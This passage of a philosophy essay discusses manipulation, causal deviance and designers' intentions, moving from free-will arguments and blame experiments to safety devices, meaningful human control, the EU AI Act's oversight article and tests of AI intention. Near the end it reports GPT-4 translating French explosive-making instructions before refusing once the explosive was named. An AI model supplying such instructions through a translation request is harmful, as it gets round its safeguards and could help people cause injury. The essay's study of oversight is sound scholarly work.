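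Robyn Repko Waller accepts for the sake of argument that Ernie isn't free, but she denies the second premise. Diana had an *effective* intention, which led her to create the zygote and so bring about what Ernie did. No such intention led to an ordinary person's existence. Buckareff finds such replies promising. As he summarizes them, the manipulated agent is carrying out the manipulator's plan, which makes him different from someone determined only by natural causes.

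Fischer takes the opposite view in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the ordinary way, and argues that even if they did so intending him to do something specific thirty years later, their intention is irrelevant to whether he is responsible for doing it. If Ernie would have been responsible without his parents' plan, it is hard to see how their intentions before he was born could remove that responsibility. Waller can answer that most parents' plans aren't effective in the way Diana's was, since parents can't foresee or ensure what their child will do. But this answer makes the difference depend partly on Diana's power and knowledge, not just on her intention.

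Suppose Diana changes her mind the next day but can't undo her work. Waller would presumably say that this makes no difference, since her intention has already had its effect. Now suppose that lightning assembles a second zygote, atom for atom the same, and that it leads to the same life. On Waller's view, this second Ernie may be free while the first is not. That is odd, but less odd than the corresponding claim about action, because many philosophers accept that responsibility depends partly on a person's history. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) agrees with Mele on this but maintains that compatibilists can meet the challenge of the zygote argument.

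Both sides in this dispute can accept that Ernie acts intentionally. Mele's description of the case assumes that he does, and the question is whether he is free and responsible. Yet the nerves that connect Ernie's intention to his arm's movement are there because Diana wanted him to do this very thing. If carrying out a designer's intention were enough to make a causal link deviant, those nerves would prevent Ernie from intentionally raising his arm.

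Buckareff could reply that Ernie's nerves are part of Ernie, whereas the fail-safe is foreign to the patient. But this difference can't come from the designer's intention, because Diana designed the nerves as deliberately as the surgeon designed the implant. Ernie's nerves would also have carried the opposite intention if he had formed it, though Diana knew he wouldn't, while the surgeon's implant would not have let the patient sign a will in her nephew's favour.

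## Experiments on interference, authorship and blame

Buckareff's argument about the fail-safe starts from a widely shared intuition that the neurophysiologist's patient doesn't act. Most of the people known to share it are philosophers. Psychologists have given related stories to thousands of other people, but mostly asked them who was to blame. Engineers have built devices that move a person's finger just before she would have moved it herself, and asked how the movement felt. Neither question is the same as whether someone acted intentionally, so the results bear on the fail-safe only indirectly.

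### A third party who wanted it to happen

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), asked 78 people to read about a government that destroys its own country's farm machinery and food stores, either by accident or as part of a secret plan to make hungry industrial workers attack a village across the border. In both versions, the workers hear that the village has food, raid it and kill people, without knowing of any plan. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the workers should be blamed. The average rating was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was planned.

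In a second study, with 334 people, the government always planned an attack on one village, and the workers attacked either that village or another one. Blame averaged 3.89 when they attacked the intended village and 4.27 when they attacked the other. Phillips and Shaw conclude that a third party's intention matters only when the act matches it precisely. The study doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the difference is small, no group read about an accidental shortage, and the two versions also differed in whether the government foresaw the attack.

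In later studies, they tried to explain this drop in blame. Participants agreed more strongly that the government *made* the workers attack when it had planned the attack, and this judgement statistically accounted for part of the drop. Their view of how badly the third party had behaved did not account for any of it. In the last study, 300 people read one of four such stories. They again blamed the person who did the deed less when a third party had intended it (4.20 against 5.15), but they rated the influence of the *situation* about the same either way. They apparently saw the third party as controlling the person from a distance, but not as putting the person under more pressure.

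Like the surgeon who built the fail-safe, the government has done its part before the workers decide anything. But it influences them by making them hungry, and they respond with their own reasoning, as Plum would if a treacherous friend told him the football result. Almost everyone would agree that the workers raid the village intentionally. Another agent's intention can therefore lower blame for a clearly intentional act, so a drop in blame is not evidence that nobody acted.

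Some earlier experiments found no such effect. Phillips and Shaw describe one by Lagnado and Channon in which a woman gives her sick husband an overdose, and the ambulance centre then ignores her call. Participants blamed the centre no less when she had given the overdose on purpose. Phillips and Shaw point out that she wanted her husband to die but didn't intend the centre to ignore her call. The surgeon does intend what his patient's hand will do, so his intention is the kind that lowered blame for the workers.

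### Taking manipulation apart

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments with 480 people in each. They excluded another 121 to 202 people from each experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension question or taking part twice from the same IP address. Each participant read a version of one of six stories. In one, Cedric is having breakfast in Manhattan when something falls from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee near him. A businessman jumps up and overturns a table, which knocks Cedric backwards, and Cedric dies.

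Murray and Lombrozo varied what fell, why it fell and what the businessman intended. Participants rated his moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role on a seven-point scale, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings.

Three changes to the first cause made no significant difference to the businessman's rating. It didn't matter whether a person or something non-human, such as a pigeon or a robot, set things off by accident. Nor did it matter whether the person did so by an intentional act, or foresaw the businessman's reaction. Four other comparisons did make a difference. The table describes them by way of the Manhattan story, but the ratings are averages over all six stories, in the versions where the second person means to kill:

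| One version | Rating | Other version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| To kill Cedric, a tourist drops a drug that makes the businessman want to kill | 3.52 | A pigeon drops a nut, which splashes the businessman with hot coffee | 5.74 |
| The tourist drops the nut to make him jump | 5.47 | The tourist foresees that he will jump but doesn't aim at it | 5.83 |
| The tourist makes him jump in order to kill Cedric | 4.87 | The tourist makes him jump, foreseeing the death but not aiming at it | 5.44 |
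| The tourist uses the drug to kill Cedric | 3.63 | The tourist uses the hot coffee to kill Cedric | 5.42 |

The ratings differ most between the tourist with the drug and the pigeon, but this comparison is a poor test of whether a designer matters because it changes two things at once. The pigeon has no plan, and it also affects the businessman by a different route, since hot coffee gives him a reason to jump and the drug gives him a new desire. Changing only the tourist's aims lowers the businessman's rating by about half a point or less, while changing only the route from coffee to drug lowers it by 1.8.

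Even the half-point difference may have little to do with being controlled. Participants also rated the tourist less responsible when the businessman meant to kill Cedric, although the businessman formed that intention later and couldn't have affected what the tourist did. Murray and Lombrozo found that the first agent's effect on the second was significantly larger than the reverse effect only in the two experiments that involved the drug or something like it. People may simply hold each agent less responsible when another agent wants the same result. Phillips and Shaw's evidence counts somewhat against this, because their participants' opinion of the third party's conduct didn't explain the drop in blame. But that evidence consists of statistical relations between participants' answers, which can't establish how people arrived at those answers.

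Murray and Lombrozo suggest an explanation for both directions. Someone who wants an outcome will usually find another way to bring it about if the first way fails. The outcome then depends less on other people, so we hold them less responsible. If this is right, we should expect the surgeon to reduce his patient's responsibility less than a manipulator who stays at the controls would, because the surgeon can't try anything else while he is asleep.

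They also use their results to argue against Pereboom. The second agent's rating fell below the middle of the scale only when the manipulator bypassed that agent's ordinary reasoning, which determinism by itself doesn't do. So by ordinary intuitions, a manipulation that excuses Plum differs from determinism in a relevant way.

### The missing comparison

One could test whether a designer's intention matters by keeping the drug and changing only how it got into the coffee. For example, the pill might roll off the roof by accident. Murray and Lombrozo didn't include that version, but they report a similar study by Adam Feltz. Participants held a man less responsible when another agent manipulated him than when the manipulation came from a brain tumour. This is probably the best experimental support for the proxy view, which treats the surgeon's implant differently from the scar tissue. But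 the study concerns responsibility, and Feltz's manipulator interfered with the man's desires, whereas the fail-safe doesn't affect the patient's desires.

The same limit applies to the drug. It bypasses the businessman's reasoning, but the implant doesn't bypass the patient's, so the large effect of bypassing gives us no reason to expect people to deny that she signed it.

A device that doesn't intervene raises fewer doubts. Murray and Lombrozo report that Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter found that people distinguish actual manipulation from the mere possibility of it. This agrees with Frankfurt's judgment that Jones, whom Black could have controlled but didn't, is morally responsible for what he did.

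None of these experiments involved a device between an intention and the movement that fulfils it. An experimenter could test such a case by having half the participants read the version with the surgeon's implant and the other half the version with the scar tissue, then asking both groups whether the woman signed the will intentionally and whether she is responsible for its contents.

### Judgements of blame and judgements of intention

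Asking both questions would be important because the answers can differ. Martin and Cushman (2016) discuss Charles Whitman, who had a brain tumour and killed 13 people in an attack he had planned in detail. Many people feel that the tumour partly excuses him. Martin and Cushman note that his behaviour was still intentional in any ordinary sense, and suggest that a lack of control may reduce blame by making the person seem less of a *cause* of what happened. Phillips and Shaw's participants may have reasoned similarly when they said that the government made the workers attack.

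Blame and praise also don't reflect control equally. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that lack of control reduces blame for harmful outcomes much more than it reduces praise for helpful ones. Observers might therefore praise the patient if her hand signs a generous gift to a hospital, regardless of how they think the implant works, but look harder for a reason to excuse her if it signs a will that ruins her nephew.

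Moral judgement can also affect people's answers when they are asked directly about intention. In experiments by Joshua Knobe that Kupfer et al. describe, people judged a side effect intentional when it harmed the environment but not when it helped. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, found a similar asymmetry in cases of deviance, such as when a gunman's hand slips as he fires but the bullet bounces off a rock and hits his target anyway. People regarded such results as more intentional when the act was immoral than when it was morally neutral. Deviance also seems to affect moral judgement. Phillips and Shaw cite work by Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom in which people judged an agent differently depending on how deviant the causal chain was, even when the intention was the same and the outcome equally bad.

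This matters for the philosophical examples because they differ morally as well as causally. The neurophysiologist's patient reaches for a glass of water, whereas Plum commits murder and the climber's companion falls to his death. If the moral character of an act affects whether people call it intentional, we can't assume that verdicts on these cases differ only because the causal chains do.

The results also make it risky to appeal to shared intuition to support the proxy view. People seem inclined to credit an event to whoever wanted it, even when that person's desire did not affect the situation in which someone else acted. That inclination could explain why a designer's intention seems to stop the patient from being the author of the action. A defender of the proxy view can reply that people are right to think this way, because control depends partly on what others intend. But the defender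 needs a reason to trust the inclination here, since it also led people to hold the tourist less responsible because of what the businessman wanted later.

### Moving a finger before its owner does

Engineers have studied interference from the point of view of the person whose body moves, by measuring the *sense of agency*, the feeling of having started and controlled a movement oneself. A person can have this feeling without agency, which requires actually having started and controlled the movement. Pears's gunman, for example, sincerely claims to have moved his finger when lightning moved it.

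In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) attached electrodes to the forearms of 12 people. A brief electrical pulse made the ring finger bend and tap a touchscreen, while vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling. The participants had to tap as quickly as possible when a target appeared, which took them 267 milliseconds on average without the pulse. In 600 trials, the pulse came at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after it. After each tap, they rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

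When the pulse came within 10 milliseconds of the target's appearance, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds after the target, the rating was 6.81, but by then most people would have tapped anyway. A pulse 160 milliseconds after the target made people tap about 80 milliseconds sooner than they otherwise would have, but they still felt to a considerable degree that the tap was theirs. In a second study, Kasahara and colleagues found that this timing preserved the feeling significantly better than the usual way of stimulating muscles.

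The device followed a clock and didn't detect anyone's intention, so the pulse would have bent a participant's finger even if she had changed her mind at the last moment. A tap that the pulse alone produced was therefore not her intentional action, even though she intended to tap and felt that she had. It wasn't a case of causal deviance either, just as the climb of an aircraft isn't when the aircraft pulls up just before the pilot's hand moves. But at 160 milliseconds, her own command may already have been on its way to the muscle, so some of these taps may have been partly hers. That would also help to explain why the ratings rose as the pulse came later.

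The exact timing probably doesn't generalise. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) repeated the stimulation with 12 people and timed the pulse separately for each, on average 116 milliseconds after a signal to press a key. Their participants felt less agency than those in the 2019 study. Tanaka and colleagues think this is partly because their participants could compare the stimulation with conditions in which they pressed the key and nothing forced the finger to move. They mention another replication in which ratings of the same stimulation differed between two parts of the study. They also report, from other work, that people lost all feeling of control in half the trials with a speed-up of only about 40 milliseconds.

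In another condition, Tanaka and colleagues used a magnetic pulse to make the motor cortex more excitable without moving the finger. Participants rated these key presses significantly higher than the electrically forced ones, and close to those made with a sham pulse aimed at another part of the brain. The magnetic pulse makes it easier for a person to send her own signal, so it is more like the assistant who holds the patient's wires than the neurophysiologist who moves her arm. The participants' feelings fit the usual verdicts on those two cases, although a sample of 12 could easily miss a small difference between the magnetic and sham pulses.

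The feeling of agency may have practical effects even when it is partly mistaken. *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, 2021) found that people who trained with stimulation that preserved this feeling reacted 8.1 milliseconds faster once the electrodes were off. They produced those later taps entirely on their own, so the result doesn't settle who produced the taps during training.

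### When the device and the person disagree

The 2019 task favoured the device because it allowed only one action. Tanaka and colleagues report that people feel much less agency when the task requires a decision, particularly if the device moves them after they have decided not to move. In *myo action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier stimulation forces a single outcome and overrides what the user intends. They read the electrical activity of the user's muscles so that the stimulation speeds up the movement she has chosen. By the tests for a prosthesis, this is an improvement however it feels, because the movement now depends on her intention.

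A fail-safe of Buckareff's kind hides disagreement between the device and the patient, because it never makes a movement she hasn't chosen. If it acted quickly enough, she would probably feel that she had signed the will herself, and might notice something odd only when she tried to leave her nephew some money and her hand stayed still. She would feel this just as strongly if a neurophysiologist matched all her intentions without delay, so we can't use her confidence that she signed to decide whether Buckareff is right.

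## What designers' intentions mean for oversight

A hospital pump delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein at whatever rate the nurse enters. Suppose the manufacturer builds in a limit, so that the pump runs at 10 millilitres an hour whenever a nurse enters more. The engineer who chose the limit wanted nobody to exceed it, and although she has since retired, it still applies to every pump on the ward. The surgeon was also absent when his implant carried out his wishes, although he meant harm and the engineer meant well.

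When a nurse enters 8 and the patient receives 8, Buckareff's argument seems to imply that the nurse hasn't given that dose intentionally, because the pump is carrying out the engineer's intentions by proxy. Buckareff was writing about free will, so applying his argument to safety equipment is an inference, and he might reject it. Even if he accepted it, the nurse would still have typed the number intentionally, since the pump operates only after that basic action. Most safeguards outside the body leave people a basic action that they still perform intentionally, but an implant between a patient's brain and her hand does not.

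### Three aims of oversight

People install safeguards to prevent harm, but they may also use oversight to determine who should be held responsible for what happened. They may also want to learn what the overseen person or machine would do without the safeguard. The hospital might want to know this to decide which nurses need more training.

Preventing harm doesn't depend on whether a safeguard defeats intentional action. If 15 millilitres an hour would stop a patient's breathing, a limit of 10 saves him whether or not the nurse counts as having intentionally given him the 10 he received. The same is true of an aircraft that pulls itself out of a dive. An engineer who cares only about harm can ignore causal deviance and ask whether the limit is in the right place.

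Whether a device acts on its designer's behalf does affect who should answer for the result. Suppose a nurse with a grudge knows that a frail patient can't tolerate 9 millilitres of a drug an hour, and enters 9. The pump delivers it because 9 is below the engineer's limit, and the patient dies. If the nurse didn't give him the drug intentionally because the pump was carrying out the engineer's intention, we can blame her only for typing a number in the hope that he would die. That is hard to believe, which is another reason to doubt the proxy view. A defender could answer that the engineer's intention was too general to displace the nurse's. But most designers of safeguards have only general intentions, so this answer would exempt most safeguards from Buckareff's argument.

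Now suppose a nurse enters 14 because a badly burned patient needs it, but the pump gives him only 10. She hasn't intentionally left him in pain. If anyone is to blame, it is for something earlier, such as the choice of the pump's limit or the hospital's failure to tell her about it.

If the pump records only the rates it delivers, the limit also makes it harder for the hospital to learn what the nurse entered. A recorded rate of 10 might mean that she entered 10, 14 or, by a dangerous slip, 100. Below the limit, the hospital can tell from the record what she entered. It therefore loses this evidence at the point where the delivered rate stops depending on her intention, which is also where she stops giving that exact rate intentionally.

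This connection isn't perfect. When a neurophysiologist faithfully carries out a patient's intentions, observers get excellent evidence of what the patient intends, even though most philosophers deny that the patient is acting. Frankfurt's Jones does act when he votes, but someone who knows only that a computer would have forced the same vote can't tell what he would have done without the computer. To learn about the agent, we need to know both whether the agent acted and what the device did on that occasion.

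The obvious remedy is to record each number before the pump changes it, but a nurse who knows about the limit may stop checking her figures because she expects the pump to catch her mistakes. Her entries would then show how she works with the safeguard, and she might be more careful without it.

### Meaningful human control

A related debate concerns weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners demanded that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but few who endorsed the phrase explained it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out to explain it, and points out that a human presence isn't enough, since someone whose task is to press a button whenever a light comes on may have no meaningful control.

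They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, but extend the mechanism that has to respond to reasons so that it includes machines and the people who build and use them. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
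- *Tracing.* It is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who properly understands it.

A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies illustrates tracking. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The program fails for much the same reason as the nervous arm movement that happens to cover the intended distance. In both cases the result is correct but depends on the wrong thing.

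Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the reasons a system tracks can belong to designers, programmers or legislators rather than the operator. They add that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. So a safeguard doesn't fail the tracking test merely because its designer is absent or has unpleasant aims. People may disagree about which reasons are relevant, and this is partly a moral question.

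The engineer chose the pump's limit to protect patients, and for most patients it does. When the burned patient needs 14, the same concern is a reason to give him more, and the engineer would presumably raise the limit if she were on the ward. But she isn't there, so the pump still delivers 10, carrying out her instruction without responding to the reason she gave it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't discuss this case, but their account seems to imply that carrying out a designer's intention isn't enough for meaningful human control, even control by the designer. Unless someone present can change it, a fixed safeguard tracks the designer's reasons only in the circumstances she provided for. The surgeon's implant fails more plainly after he has forgiven the nephew, because it still blocks wills he no longer has any reason to block.

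An absent designer can pass the tracing test more easily. A drunk driver who can't control his car when he crashes may still be responsible, because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, the engineer's retirement doesn't change what she understood when she set the limit.

Tracing can also lead to several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. He should find out before take-off whether the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he doesn't, and later can't prevent a crash, he may be responsible because of that earlier neglect. But he relies on engineers and inspectors, who may be at fault instead. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible. The nurse bears some responsibility for the burned patient's pain if the pump's manual states the limit and she never read it, but probably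 not if the manufacturer left the limit out.

Tracing identifies people who can answer for an outcome, but they may not be the people who brought it about. The surgeon understood exactly how his implant would work, so we can trace the patient's signature to him, but it doesn't follow that he signed the will. If scar tissue moves her hand instead and she doesn't know about it, possibly nobody understands the mechanism, yet on the link view she still signs. Meaningful human control is therefore a poor test of who acted, though it wasn't intended as one.

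In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) later tried to resolve an ambiguity in the idea and help system designers put it into practice.

### A price set nine months earlier

A legal dispute has depended on what a programmer was thinking long before his software acted. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 traded automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Its programmer had set a fallback price, favourable to B2C2, so that the software could operate safely without market data. Nine months later, an error in Quoine's software left the program without that data, and it traded at about 250 times the going rate.

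Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake. This required somebody on B2C2's side to have known about the mistake. The programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so the court looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. It asked whether he knew that traders would accept the fallback price only by mistake, and whether he designed the program to take advantage of this. Quoine couldn't establish that he did, so its argument failed.

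The court treated the designer's earlier state of mind as the relevant one, which resembles the proxy view. But no one at B2C2 decided on these trades as they happened, so there was no later human intention that the programmer's could displace. There is such an intention when the nurse enters 8 or the patient decides to sign her will. Ashton also reports the legal scholar Yeo's view that the judgment depends on the program being deterministic. For software that learns its own behaviour, Yeo suggests adapting the legal rules on agents who act for a principal.

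### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines safeguards that work in the designer's absence with powers for people who are present. It sets special rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider, which supplies the system, can build oversight measures into it before putting it on the market, identify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to take, or do both.

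As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has produced;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

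Suppose the hospital uses an AI system that counts as high-risk to choose the painkiller rate. The pump's limit is then a built-in measure that helps prevent overdoses. The power to override it gives the burned patient a better chance, because a nurse at his bedside can respond to needs the engineer didn't foresee. Under a passage from the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system should have both kinds of protection where appropriate: built-in constraints that it can't itself override, and responsiveness to its human operator. That wording leaves open whether the *operator* should be able to override the constraints, as the burned patient needs the nurse to do.

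A nurse with a stop button, like the pilot with an override switch, has guidance over the system only if she understands what it is doing and has time to stop it. This is an inference from Frankfurt's account, but it would explain why Article 14 requires understanding and alertness as well as a stop button.

Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't assign blame when oversight fails, and it doesn't itself require anyone to record what a system would have done without its built-in limits. A provider could therefore comply by using measures that prevent harm but reveal little about the system's own tendencies.

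These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The later date would probably apply to an AI system inside the pump, since Annex I includes medical devices. These dates come from an amending regulation. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than the legislators had expected.

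The amending regulation also makes a provider's intention legally important. An AI system has a "safety function" if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if the provider intends it only for convenience or efficiency. Suppose two manufacturers use identical software to cap the rate at which their pumps deliver a drug, one to prevent overdoses and the other only to save on drugs. Only the first manufacturer's software has a safety function.

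There can be good legal reasons to distinguish these pumps, because a provider is accountable for the purpose it gives its product. But those reasons don't show that a nurse who enters 8 gives the dose intentionally only when using one of them.

### Whether AI systems have intentions

If an AI system chooses the rate, we can ask whether the pump prevents the *system* from acting intentionally. This assumes that the system has intentions, but researchers dispute whether any AI system does. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the dispute in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) and cite Murray Shanahan's warning against using words such as "believes" and "intends" for AI. They respond with a definition of intention that researchers can test by observing behaviour.

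In its simplest form, the definition says that an agent intends to cause an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

Suppose Alice values the plants' growth at 10 and the effort of watering them at -2, so watering is worth 8 to her and doing nothing is worth 0. If the plants were guaranteed to grow, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is at least as good as watering, so she intends the growth. Watering also muddies her shoes, but guaranteeing muddy shoes wouldn't raise the value of doing nothing to 8, so she doesn't intend the mud.

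The definition covers part of how an agent brings about an outcome. If a robot must find coffee beans and work an espresso machine to fetch coffee, it intends those steps too. But these are steps in the agent's own model of the world, and the definition doesn't require actual events to follow them.

Ward and colleagues discuss a familiar case of deviance. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They say Louis didn't kill his uncle intentionally, because he didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle.

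That verdict is right, but Louis's mistake about the pedestrian isn't the only problem. Suppose he recognises his uncle in the road, and the sight unnerves him so much that he loses control of the car and runs his uncle over. His belief is now correct, but he still hasn't killed his uncle intentionally. The definition concerns why an agent chose an action, and Louis didn't choose to lose control. The definition can therefore avoid the wrong verdict only because we have already decided what counts as his action, which is what the causal theory was supposed to explain.

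This limits the definition's use for the fail-safe. Under the definition, the patient intends to produce a signature because she would have no reason to move her hand if the will were certain to be signed anyway. This holds whether the signal travels through healthy nerves, scar tissue, the surgeon's implant or a neurophysiologist. Ward and colleagues don't claim to settle in which of these cases she is still acting, since they distinguish the intention with which someone acts from intentional action.

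Ashton's definition of "direct intent", the strongest kind of intent in criminal law, applies to people as well as algorithms. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have chosen a different action.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. It can foresee, by its own estimate, that its action may cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or it had other actions that it could foresee were less likely to cause it.

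The foresight condition excludes freak results such as the marksman's stampede of wild pigs. But Ashton leaves out the intervening human acts that Hart and Honoré discuss, because such acts are difficult to handle in a causal framework. The definition therefore helps little with the neurophysiologist case. Ward and colleagues later adopted several of Ashton's requirements, but they also include no separate condition for intervening acts.

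Ashton's first condition also has a strange consequence for safeguards that never intervene. Suppose a monitor would have made the AI system choose 8 if the system had been about to choose anything else, but the system chooses 8 and the monitor does nothing. If we take the condition literally, the system didn't intend to choose 8, because it had no alternative. By the same reasoning, Jones didn't intend to vote for Reagan. Ashton could reply that the relevant alternatives are those the agent *believes* it has, which would fit the definition's emphasis elsewhere on the agent's own estimates.

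### Testing an agent behind a safeguard

Ward and colleagues also propose a way to discover an AI system's intentions without examining its internal workings. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. One agent ignored a coin placed directly in front of it and kept going to the end, so it did not intend to collect the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, took the coin and stopped heading for the end, so by this test it did intend to collect the coin.

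Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to make the user seek help.

However, the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal implies GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have led the system to prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful.

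A safeguard can mislead the observer in another way, although Ward and colleagues don't discuss this and it is an inference from the definition. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its AI system gives painkillers in order to relieve pain. An observer tells the system that the patient's pain has already gone, and the system lowers the rate it enters from 40 to 15. The pump is limited to 10, so it delivers 10 both times. Someone who looked only at the delivered rate would see no change and might conclude that the system didn't intend to relieve pain, but the entered rates would show a large response. They would also show that the system still requested more than the limit after it was told the pain had gone.
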